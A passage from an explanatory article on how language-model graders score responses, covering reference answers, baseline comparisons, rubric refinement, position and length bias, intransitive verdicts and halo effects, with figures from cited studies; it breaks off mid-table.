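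Better references made grading somewhat more accurate. With Llama-3.1-70B as the grader, accuracy on four of the datasets was 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from a weak 7-billion-parameter model, 85.0% with references from a 12-billion-parameter model and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o.

An expert also rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for 319 deliberately misleading pairs, without seeing the responses. GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and three other graders gained almost 2 points each. But Shi and colleagues had chosen those 23 cases because GPT-4o had misjudged them, so its score could hardly have gone down. Correcting a bad reference can therefore correct a verdict, but these gains don't measure how much human editing would improve an ordinary set of references.

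### Full-mark references and scoring bias

Li and colleagues' work on scoring prompts showed that example answers marked 1 to 4 pull scores toward their own mark. They also tested reference answers marked 5. Adding one changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the grader and the benchmark. On one benchmark, it changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores, twice the effect of reversing the order of the score levels.

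Many of these changes were improvements. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.605 on one benchmark and from 0.553 to 0.634 on the other. The higher figures come from a majority vote over three gradings, which may explain part of the gain. But full-mark references also gave some of the best results when each grader scored once.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that graders without a reference may be generous because most responses look strong in isolation. With a full-mark reference for comparison, a grader can see where a mediocre response falls short. Response B might then get a 3 for lacking warmth, instead of a 4 for meeting every requirement.

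### Training with references

Shi and colleagues then used references in training. They first trained two small policies to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. Each policy then generated five responses to every instruction and graded its own responses in pairs. The researchers trained each policy on its best and worst responses using direct preference optimization.

The Llama policy scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and 58.7 on Arena-Hard when grading used the references, compared with 67.5 and 53.8 without them. The Qwen policy gained 4.9 and 2.3 points on the same tests. Both policies improved clearly on coding and math. On creative tasks, the Llama policy gained considerably and the Qwen policy gained less. The researchers suggest that using a reference well on open-ended tasks takes more prior training, which the Llama model had received. Two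 policies are too few to establish this.

Imitation alone also worked much better here than on HealthBench. It raised the Llama policy from 25.0 to 53.9 on AlpacaEval, whereas the policy that Gunjal and colleagues trained to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4% on HealthBench, lower than the policies trained with any of the rewards they compared. Evidently, answers that work well as references for grading do not always work well as training targets.

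### How references mislead graders

A grader may mark down a good response because it differs from the reference, even with short factual answers, which should have the fewest valid alternatives. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had a model grade 624 answers as right or wrong against lists of accepted answers. It rejected 66 correct answers, mostly because the lists were incomplete, and accepted only 5 wrong ones.

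Condolence notes can be good in far more ways. The most accurate prompt in the table above instructs the grader to discourage material that goes beyond the reference. That is a sensible way to limit padding, but it could also count against the memory of the father in Response A, which isn't in the reference. A careless rubric writer can cause the same problem by turning an incidental detail of the reference into a criterion. The grader then marks down every note without that detail and can't tell that the criterion came from a single example.

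References can also be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that when a grader uses its own answer as the reference, its judgments improve on questions it answered correctly and get worse on those it got wrong, because it penalizes responses that disagree with its mistake. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a small grader given high-quality references agreed with people better than GPT-4o did when given model-written references. They recommend giving the grader a correct answer written by a person.

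Graders may not follow a reference answer even when it is correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and paired them with answers that matched one or the other. Grading became much less reliable because graders often ignored a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. Common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. The same habit would lead a grader to reject a correct reference about something that changed after its training, even if ignoring false references can be useful.

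Graders can also go wrong by rewarding responses that resemble the reference in wording or style. Asking graders to pick the response more similar to the reference helped the weaker ones but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 86.8% to 84.6%. When Shi and colleagues replaced the grader in training with ROUGE, a formula that counts words and phrases shared with the reference, the Llama policy scored 56.4 on AlpacaEval instead of 73.1. A policy trained this way on condolence notes might learn to copy the reference's greeting and sentence lengths, and perhaps details that don't apply to the recipient, such as a coffee machine.

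Finally, a reference can limit how much a policy improves. Once a policy writes notes as good as the reference, a grader that treats the reference as a perfect answer gives them all full marks, and the policy can't learn from ties. If the grader rewards closeness, a note better than the reference can score lower than a copy of it. The experiments by Shi and colleagues don't test this, because both policies scored well below DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references and scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard.

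### Remedies

For factual questions, the grader can accept an answer that matches the reference but check other evidence before rejecting one that doesn't. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that works this way. If an answer matches no reference, the grader checks it against a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A model writes the note from the question alone, so the answer can't influence it. The grader then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns its choices into a score.

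FactForm is a hybrid in which the form supplies 90% of the final score. The other 10% is a holistic judgment, the grader's estimate of the chance that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. On fresh questions, correct answers lost an average of 0.08 points out of 1, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 under three model graders that saw only the references. But FactForm was more lenient on wrong answers than the strictest of those graders, giving them 0.07 on average instead of 0.03.

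Graders can't look up whether a note is tactful, so stylistic tasks need several reference answers. For example, of three condolence notes about the death of a father, one might be funny, another formal and a third very short. If all three recall something particular about him, that feature probably matters. A detail that appears in only one, such as a coffee machine, is probably optional.

Shi and colleagues found a small benefit from extra references when the grader made a separate judgment with each one and took a majority vote. On four datasets, accuracy rose from 78.2% with one reference to 78.9%. Most of the benefit came from the first three references. Putting three references into one prompt and asking about overall similarity gave 76.2% accuracy, slightly worse than the 77.0% from a similarity prompt with one reference. The references in the voting test all came from leading chat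 models, which may give similar answers, so a more varied set might help more.

It is harder to let responses score above the reference. A developer might mark the reference 4 out of 5, but the results of Li and colleagues suggest that the grader would then give too many responses a 4. It is safer to replace the references as the policy improves, or to use strong answers only to write the criteria, so that no single answer defines a perfect score.

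### Criteria that separate strong responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, developed the second approach. They begin with a mathematical argument that a training reward needs to be most accurate among the best responses. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model, with a strength of β. The ideal result of this balance multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose the original model's responses are spread evenly over rewards from 0 to 1, and let q(r) be the true quality of a response with reward r. After training, the average quality is

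average quality = ∫₀¹ q(r) e^(r/β) dr / ∫₀¹ e^(r/β) dr

The exponential gives high-reward responses most of the weight. If β is 0.1, the top tenth of responses by reward accounts for 63% of the average and the bottom half for only 0.7%. Ranking a good note above an excellent one can therefore do a lot of harm, while confusing a terrible note with a poor one does almost none. The argument leaves out random grading noise, because it assumes that the reward depends only on true quality and that the only possible error is putting responses in the wrong order.

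Ordinary checklists are weak in just this region, because several strong responses may meet every item. Zhang and colleagues look for what separates them.

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A grader scores a pool of responses from other models with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 receives the two highest-scoring responses and the rubric, identifies what distinguishes them, and adds or refines criteria accordingly.
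4. The process repeats with the revised rubric, which may pick out a different pair.

In one medical case, two strong responses about a patient with serious symptoms had the same score. The new criterion asked whether the response said that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did. For the condolence note, suppose two notes meet all five items and tell a story about the father, but only one also says what he meant to the people around him. GPT-4.1 might add a criterion for that. But it has to judge which differences matter, and a mistaken preference becomes part of the rubric.

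The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with rubrics built from different pools of responses. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pool had 16 responses per prompt from several leading models. Win rates are against a finished model of the same size, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Rubric | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate |
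|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, from the prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% |
| Refined with 4 great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

Stronger responses and more rounds of refinement both produced better rubrics. Diversity added 0.7 to 3 points to the win rates. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, a choice made to keep differences in taste out of the experiment. HealthBench scores also rose, which is a useful check because they rely on physicians' criteria.

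In training, performance also peaked early and then fell quickly with the initial rubrics or those refined with only one pair. The decline came much later with the repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics.

A direct test of the rubrics mostly supports the theory. On pairs of strong responses, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and using four great pairs raised this to 49.2%. On weaker responses, agreement rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. Ties counted as errors, so some of the improvement may have come from longer or more detailed rubrics producing fewer ties. The diverse rubrics scored slightly lower on the strong pairs, at 47.9%, but trained better policies, so accuracy among the best responses can't fully explain policy quality.

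Refining a rubric using a pool of strong responses avoids several of the problems with a single reference answer. The grader isn't shown the strong responses, so it can't reward similarity to them, and a response that meets the criteria in a new way can still get full marks. But the pool has to contain better responses than the policy produces. Once the policy's responses are as good as any in the pool, a developer could add them and refine the rubric again.

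## Comparing a response with a baseline response

A baseline response is only something to beat. Unlike a reference answer, it can be mediocre or even wrong.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test that used both a reference answer and a baseline response. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reference answer to each prompt after reading three models' attempts. Using that reference, it then graded one response from the model being tested and one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was the baseline for every model tested.

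Suppose the baseline for the condolence prompt is a plain note: "I was so sorry to hear about your father. Please take all the time you need." Response A would almost certainly beat it. Response B might win because it says more, or lose because it sounds less sincere. The grader compares whole notes, so the verdict is a holistic judgment whether or not the grader uses a checklist.

### From verdicts to a score

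The usual score is the win rate, which counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of comparisons

Some tests also give more weight to clear wins and losses. The *Chatbot Arena* test gave 10 points for a win, 5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and counted a clear win or loss three times. A model with one clear win and two narrow losses would average 6.0 instead of 3.3.

Model graders often favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt, which is known as position bias. In *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of texts in both orders, so the better text came first exactly half the time. The grader scored the first text higher in about 60% of cases. Its verdict matched the recorded preference in both orders for only about 500 of 1,000 pairs.

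The standard remedy for position bias is to grade each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a grader picks the first of two equally good notes 60% of the time, each note wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, for an average of 50%. A stricter rule counts a win only if the same note wins both times, and a tie otherwise.

Rating each response separately can be as accurate as comparing them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people very well under both methods, though separate ratings produced more ties. Agreement was higher for easier pairs, rising from 70% to nearly 100% as the performance gap between the two models widened.

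### Benchmarks with a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline lets evaluators add a model to a ranking without comparing it with every other model. Comparing 20 models directly with one another takes 190 pairings, while comparing each with a baseline takes 20. The original Arena-Hard used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as its baseline. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) notes that the grader was another version of GPT-4. Any preference for the grader's own style could therefore have helped the baseline. Version 2.0 replaced the baseline with o3-mini for difficult prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing.

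AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's responses to 805 simpler instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often the model would win if its responses were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

WildBench, which Lin, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines comparison with a checklist. Its 1,024 tasks come from real conversations with chatbots, and each has its own list of questions for the grader to consider before choosing one of five verdicts, from "much better" to "much worse". The grader compares each model's response with responses from three baseline models of different strengths, so that the comparison is challenging for strong models but still winnable for weak ones. To limit the grader's bias toward longer responses, WildBench counts a narrow win as a tie if the winning response is much longer.

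The table shows how closely these benchmarks' rankings or scores matched human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. For contrast, it also includes MT-Bench, which rates responses without a baseline.

| Benchmark | Li and colleagues (Spearman) | *Auto-Arena* (2024) (Spearman) | Lin and colleagues (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.949 | 0.857 | 0.91 |
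| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.881 | 0.821 | 0.89 |
| MT-Bench | 0.907 | 0.829 | – |
| WildBench, comparisons | – | – | 0.98 |
| WildBench, separate ratings | – | – | 0.95 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and different versions of the human ranking. Li and colleagues used 20 models and a human ranking adjusted for length and formatting. When they adjusted Arena-Hard's verdicts in the same way, its correlation rose to 0.986. *Auto-Arena* used at most nine models, so the gaps in its column amount to one or two swaps between adjacent models in the ranking. Each study also found the highest correlation for its own benchmark, which was 0.917 in *Auto-Arena*.

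Using a baseline doesn't by itself guarantee better agreement, since MT-Bench did slightly better than AlpacaEval in the two columns that list both benchmarks. The WildBench figures are a closer test because both of its methods use the checklists, and comparison had a small advantage there. All of these figures concern models from 2024 and the first version of Arena-Hard, so they don't establish how well version 2.0 ranks current models.

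### Drawing the baseline from the policy's own responses

A policy in training can soon outgrow a fixed baseline. *Writing-Zero* avoids this by choosing a new baseline from each group of responses.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the baseline for the whole group.
3. The grader compares each response with the baseline. It writes principles suited to the prompt and the pair, critiques both texts, and scores each from 0 to 10.
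4. A response gets a reward of +1 if its score is higher than the baseline's and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a loss.
5. The algorithm discards the prompt if the verdicts are too one-sided, meaning that the sum of the rewards, ignoring its sign, is more than 0.6 times the group size.
6. On the remaining prompts, the reward serves directly as the advantage, without GRPO's subtraction of the mean or division by the standard deviation.

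A random opponent may seem a crude standard, but it works well on average. Suppose the grader's verdicts are consistent and there are no ties. The response ranked k-th wins whenever the draw falls on one of the 16 − k responses below it. Before any prompts are discarded, its average reward over all possible draws is

average reward = 2(16 − k)/16 − 1 = 1 − k/8

The best response has an average reward of 0.875, the eighth 0 and the last −1, so the average reward reflects the full ranking. Each group needs only about 16 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120.

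With consistent verdicts, the filter in step 5 discards the prompt if the baseline is among the four best or three worst responses, which happens in 7 of 16 draws. A noisier grader would produce fewer lopsided groups.

Jia and colleagues considered using the best response from an earlier round as the baseline, but the policy improved so quickly that such responses became weak opponents. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also draws the baseline from the current group, but samples a separate opponent for each response. This adds some luck, since a weak response may draw an even weaker opponent. The reward is +2 for a win and −2 for a loss, with a penalty of up to 5 for a response of unsuitable length. An overlong poem that wins its comparison can therefore receive a lower reward than one of suitable length that loses.

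The main *Writing-Zero* experiment compared this method with GRPO using an ordinary reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. When training started from a 32-billion-parameter base model, the policy trained by comparison scored 3.84 on the developers' own writing test, and the policy trained with the reward model scored 2.83. When training started from a model already tuned for writing, the scores were 3.93 and 3.69. People also compared 166 pairs of responses from these last two policies. They saw no difference in 120 pairs, preferred the comparison-trained policy in 28 and preferred the other in 18, a difference that chance could easily produce.

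Surprisingly, the pairwise grader was less accurate than the reward model. On a set of creative and workplace writing, it agreed with the recorded preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the reward model. The experiment changed both the grader and the training algorithm, so it doesn't show which was responsible for the better policy. Neither reward used a checklist, so the experiment provides no evidence about checklists either.

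### Competing with a stronger response

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy by comparing its responses with progressively better ones. For each writing task, the researchers collected responses from four leading models and the untrained policy, and had a grader rank them by quality. The policy first competes against the lowest-ranked response, which is often the untrained policy's. If it wins, it moves to the next-higher-ranked response when that task comes up again. The reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

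The grader always receives the policy's response second. Lei and colleagues expected graders to favor the first response, so this order makes it harder for the policy to win and avoids having to grade each pair in both orders. But it relies on the grader having that bias. The *Writing-Zero* grader favored the later response after its first stage of training, so the same order would have helped the policy. Even a bias toward the first response can turn a narrow win that the policy deserved into a loss.

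The strength of the baseline response greatly affected the results of training. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 83.71 on WritingBench. When each task kept the same baseline response throughout training, the score rose to 86.98 with responses from Qwen-Plus and to 86.80 with the policy's own earlier responses. With the best available response to each task, the score fell to 82.51, because the policy at first won too rarely to learn much.

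Having the policy face the opponents in order of increasing strength gave the best result, 87.23. This schedule averaged 84.49 across three writing benchmarks, compared with 83.41 when the policy faced opponents of mixed strength in no particular order. The standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.23, so the benefit is probably real but modest.

### Criteria written for each pair

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, add criteria to the comparison. The grader first lists the important differences between a response and its baseline. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences, following a general guide to what matters, and compares the two responses on each criterion. A verdict vₖ runs from −2, if the response is much worse than the baseline, to +2, if it is much better. A formula combines the verdicts using the weights wₖ:

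s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

The system also checks requirements that can be verified from the response alone, such as a word limit. Each check φ_c is +1 if the response passes and −1 if it fails, and the reward is

R = s + γ Σ φ_c

where γ sets how much the checks count. In training, the baseline comes from the policy's own group, as in *Writing-Zero*.

Suppose Response B is the baseline for Response A. The grader might write one criterion about whether the note shows that its author knew the father, with a weight of 3, and another about whether it offers specific help, with a weight of 2. If A is much better on the first and much worse on the second, s is (3×2 − 2×2)/5, or 0.4. Suppose also that the user asked for fewer than 100 words and γ is 0.5. A's reward is then 0.9 if it keeps to the limit and −0.1 if it doesn't. Because the checks are added rather than averaged, six of them can move the reward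 six times as far as one.

Notes A and B both name the father, so naming him would not become a criterion here, though a fixed checklist would include it. But criteria written for one pair may not suit another, so scores against different baselines aren't comparable.

### Every pair under every criterion

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, keep one set of criteria per prompt but compare every response with every other. For a group of G responses, each response's win rate on each criterion is

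Mᵢₖ = (wins + ½ × ties of response i on criterion k) / (G − 1)

These win rates form a matrix with a row for each response and a column for each criterion. If every condolence note names the father, all of them tie on that criterion and its column contains only 0.5. A column with more variation gets more weight, and correlated columns get less because they may measure the same thing. The method then combines these weights with importance ratings that a model gave the criteria beforehand.

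The final reward is not a weighted average. The method builds an imaginary best response from the highest weighted value in each column and an imaginary worst one from the lowest, and measures how far each real response is from both:

reward = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

Policies trained with this formula averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.83 for policies trained with an ordinary weighted average that used the same matrix and weights.

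Comparing responses in pairs requires many calls to the grader. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so judging four criteria separately takes 112 calls, compared with eight for rating each response once. Asking about all the criteria in a single call per pair cut the number of calls to 28 and lowered the average only slightly, to 62.23.

### Comparisons versus separate scores

Three of these projects also tested a version that scored each response on its own.

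| Test | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| *Writing-RL*, WritingBench after training | 84.50 | 86.98 |
| *Open Rubric System*, accuracy on four grading benchmarks | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| *Open Rubric System*, five tests after training | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| *MatrixReward*, four tests after training | 57.86 | 63.02 |

Comparison did better in every test, but each result has a complication. In the *Writing-RL* test, only the comparing grader had a strong model's response, so the extra information may have helped it, as a reference answer would. That can't explain the whole gain, because the policy did almost as well when its responses were compared with its own earlier ones.

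The *Open Rubric System* results suggest that the main benefit may come from how the grader chooses its criteria. When the grader wrote them from the prompt alone, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 86.2%, almost the same as with separate scores (86.1%) and well below the full system's 90.7%. When it saw both responses but did not explicitly list their differences, accuracy was 88.9%. Comparison helped most where people's tastes matter. On a set of Chinese conversations with real users' votes, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.3%, while on JudgeBench it rose by only 0.7 points.

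In training, most of the system's 1.9-point gain came from two of the five tests, one on following many instructions at once and one on how well the policy itself grades writing. The comparison-trained policy scored slightly lower on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. The experiment used a single policy, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

*MatrixReward* had the largest gain, but the same model graded the responses in training and in the final tests. Of the 5.2-point average gain, 3.3 points came from AlpacaEval, where that model compared the policy's responses with a baseline. On WritingBench, which rates each response on its own, the gain was 1.85 points. Training by comparison may partly teach a policy to win comparisons judged by that particular model.

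### Finding new criteria by comparison

Comparing responses can also add criteria to an ordinary checklist, as Zhang and colleagues did with pairs of strong responses from other models. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) has a model do this during training with the policy's own responses. In one example, the question is how to test whether a reaction produces carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires only that the response mention limewater turning milky. Two responses mention it and get full marks, though one adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. Comparing the two reveals this difference, which can become a new criterion.

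For each prompt, the method takes eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version of it. A model lists differences within the pairs that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria, and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria, and the grader then scores every response individually on the longer list.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for filling such gaps. If the true reward is a weighted sum of all relevant criteria, the error in the direction of a training step is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a relevant criterion therefore lowers this limit. The argument assumes that the new criteria are correct and have the right weights, but criteria suggested by a model may be wrong or have the wrong weights.

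They trained one 7-billion-parameter policy on general prompts and another on science prompts, starting with human-written rubrics in both cases.

| Rubric used in training | General prompts, rubric score | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus the universal requirement | 59.4 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
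| Plus criteria from comparisons | 63.2 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

(The last row uses pairs from the current policy and the previous training step. The GPQA-Diamond column is for the policy trained on science prompts.)

Criteria found by comparing responses did best in every column. On general prompts they were 0.3 points ahead of criteria drawn from single responses, but on Arena-Hard the gap was 5.4 points. On GPQA-Diamond, their lead over the human-written rubrics was about four questions.

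The table also includes the test that Viswanathan and colleagues didn't run, which adds their universal requirement to an existing checklist. The addition helped slightly on two measures and hurt on one, so a fixed general item could not replace criteria based on the policy's actual responses.

### When nearly every comparison has the same result

A win rate depends on the baseline as well as the response. If two models beat a weak baseline on 97% and 98% of prompts, the test barely separates them, though one may be much better than the other. A stronger baseline could separate them more clearly, but might be too strong to separate weaker models.

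If responses almost always win or almost always lose against the baseline during training, all the responses in a group often get the same verdict, and the policy learns nothing from the tie. For example, if each response independently has a 95% chance of beating the baseline, the chance that all eight responses in a group win is 66%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is less than 1%.

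Choosing the baseline from the policy's own group keeps the comparison fair but makes the responses harder to tell apart. When the *Open Rubric System* trained a policy, the share of comparisons judged "same" rose from about 30% to 45% in the first 70 steps. The same grader judged only 6% to 20% of pairs "same" on the public benchmarks, where the responses came from more varied sources.

### Verdicts that form a circle

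A set of comparisons may not yield a consistent ranking. For example, a grader who compares three condolence notes in pairs, and prefers whichever note is better on at least two of three qualities, could prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | X | Y | Z |
| Practical help | Y | Z | X |
| Brevity | Z | X | Y |

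Note X beats note Y on warmth and brevity, Y beats note Z on warmth and help, and Z beats X on help and brevity. Such verdicts are called intransitive. No note is best, even though the grader made no mistake on any single quality.

The choice of baseline then determines which note training favors. If X is the baseline, Z wins and Y loses; if Y is the baseline, X wins and Z loses. Comparing every pair gives each note an overall win rate of one half, which correctly shows that none is ahead. A fixed baseline hides the problem because the other notes are never compared with each other. A model with a higher win rate against the baseline might still lose to a lower-ranked model in a direct comparison.

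The *Open Rubric System* can rank response A above B, B above C, and C above A, because it may write different criteria for each pair. An ordinary checklist score can't produce this kind of cycle, since each response gets one number that doesn't depend on which response it is compared with.

### The pull of length

Running the comparison in both orders corrects for a judge's bias toward a position, but not for a bias toward longer responses. In experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, training on human-written rubrics raised the policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but its length-controlled win rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%. With the criteria found by comparison, the win rate was 55.0% and the length-controlled win rate was 30.4%. Most of the apparent improvement on this benchmark was therefore associated with longer responses.

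A statistical correction for length may penalize a response that is longer for a good reason, such as the condolence note that includes a memory of the father. Asking people to compare responses of similar length would be a more direct check, but it would leave out many of the pairs on which the policy changed most.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

Like the single score from implicit aggregation, a win over the baseline doesn't show which criteria the response met. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to pairwise grading. They note that a developer with item-by-item scores can still get a preference by comparing the two responses' totals.

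A grader that returns only the winner omits the scores on individual criteria, which can be useful in training as well as in checking the grader's work. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a grader compare pairs of responses but score each response on every criterion. It used the weighted totals to determine wins and losses, and the separate scores to find which criteria the better responses already met. It then multiplied each criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P is how fully those responses met it. A criterion at 0.9 keeps about 1% of its original weight and one at 0.5 keeps 25%, before the weights are rescaled to their original total. With the same grader and rubrics, this raised the average benchmark score by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed rule, depending on the model being trained.

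The objection therefore applies only to comparisons that give a bare verdict. The *Open Rubric System* and *MatrixReward* both record a verdict for each criterion, but these verdicts are still relative. If A and its baseline both omit the offer of help, they tie on that criterion, and you can't tell from the tie that both notes failed. A developer who needs to know whether responses meet a minimum standard still has to check them individually.

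## Halo and carryover between item scores and the overall score

A hybrid rubric usually asks the grader for several item verdicts and an overall score in the same reply. The grader's impression of the whole response can then affect the item verdicts, and the verdicts it has already written can affect the overall score.

With a holistic weight of 2/7, the two condolence notes tie at 0.83. Suppose the grader answers the five checklist items first, and answering "yes" to all five for B raises the overall rating of B from 0.4 to 0.7. B then wins by 0.91 to 0.83, the same ranking as the checklist alone gives. Suppose instead that the grader forms an overall impression first, and a high overall rating of A leads the grader to count "I'm thinking of you" as a specific offer of help. A's checklist score then rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

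When item scores carry over into the overall score, the overall score just repeats the checklist instead of adding the information it was meant to add. Carryover in the other direction, from the overall impression to the items, distorts the item verdicts, which are the part of the grade that people can check.

### True and illusory halo

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. Army officers had rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings correlated more highly and more evenly than such different qualities plausibly could. Thorndike concluded that the officers' general feeling about each man influenced every rating.

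A grader's general feeling may have nothing to do with the work. Wikipedia's article *Halo effect* describes a 1974 experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall in which 60 male students rated essays. A third saw a photograph of an attractive woman as the author, a third saw one of an unattractive woman, and the rest saw none. On average, the students rated the writing higher when they thought the attractive woman had written it.

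Scores for two qualities can also correlate because the qualities really do occur together. A person who knew the colleague's father is likely to write a note that is both warm and specific, and an accurate grader will rate both qualities highly. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call this true halo. Illusory halo is the part of the correlation that comes from biased judgment, and it is hard to separate from true halo.

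William Cooper's 1981 review, "Ubiquitous Halo", listed five sources of illusory halo: too few observations, a general impression or striking feature that overrides the rest, criteria that are too abstract, raters who lack knowledge or don't make an effort, and distortions from memory or from beliefs about which qualities go together. Fading memory shouldn't affect a language model, but abstract criteria still do. A grader that must rate "warmth" and "sincerity" separately may be unable to tell them apart and so score the same quality twice.

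The raw correlation between ratings is a poor guide to how much of the halo is true, meaning that it reflects real relationships between the qualities rated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotaped performances in which the strength of these relationships varied widely. The differences had only a small effect on the correlations between ratings, and only extreme differences had a reliable effect.

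### Measuring residual halo

Residual halo is the correlation between a grader's ratings on different criteria that remains after a statistical model has allowed for how good each piece of work is. The model predicts each rating from the quality of the work, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the actual rating minus the predicted one. A grader shows residual halo if their residuals on different criteria tend to rise and fall together.

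Suppose two graders, P and Q, rate four condolence notes from 1 to 10 for warmth and for practical help. Each cell gives the warmth score first and the help score second.

| Note | Predicted | P's ratings | P's residuals | Q's ratings | Q's residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | +1, +1 | 4, 1 | +1, −1 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 3 | −1, −1 | 4, 4 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | 7, 6 | 8, 6 | +1, 0 | 8, 7 | +1, +1 |
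| 4 | 9, 8 | 8, 8 | −1, 0 | 8, 8 | −1, 0 |

The raw ratings for warmth and help are highly correlated for both graders (0.94 for P and 0.91 for Q), mostly because some notes are better than others. The residuals have a correlation of 0.71 for P and 0 for Q. When P is too generous about a note's warmth, it tends to be too generous about its help as well, while Q's errors on the two qualities are unrelated.

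With more than two criteria, the usual measure is the average correlation over all pairs. This average still includes more than illusory halo, because the model describes each note's quality with a single number. Two qualities that are related for some other reason, as grammar and vocabulary might be in an essay, also produce correlated residuals.

### An audit of twelve essay graders

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured residual halo in 12 language models from four developers. The models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. Each reply contained one score for each of the exam's five competencies, without explanations. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

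The predicted scores came from a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives the odds that a grader picks score level k over the level below it:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here θ is the essay's quality, α the grader's severity, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ an adjustment for which of the three gradings the score came from, and τₖ the difficulty of reaching level k.

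The mean residual halo was 0.264, and individual graders ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. A cheap Llama 4 model scored 0.16, so price did not reliably predict halo. Correlation with human scores did not show the difference either, since it was 0.50 for Nova 2 Lite and 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures describe halo among the five competency scores. The graders didn't give an overall score in the same reply, so the audit doesn't directly measure the link between item scores and an overall rating. But the same general impression could affect both the item scores and an overall rating.

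As planned, Sunkavalli compared the models with trained human raters, who had scored two sets of English school essays (sets 7 and 8 of the public ASAP collection). The human raters' residual halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7 and was 0.26 on set 8, with an overall average of 0.148. The models' mean was 0.116 higher, just above the planned threshold of 0.10. However, the models had scored Portuguese essays on a different set of criteria.

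The earlier result reversed when Sunkavalli had the models score sets 7 and 8 on the same traits as the people and calculated the residuals for models and people together.

| Essays | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
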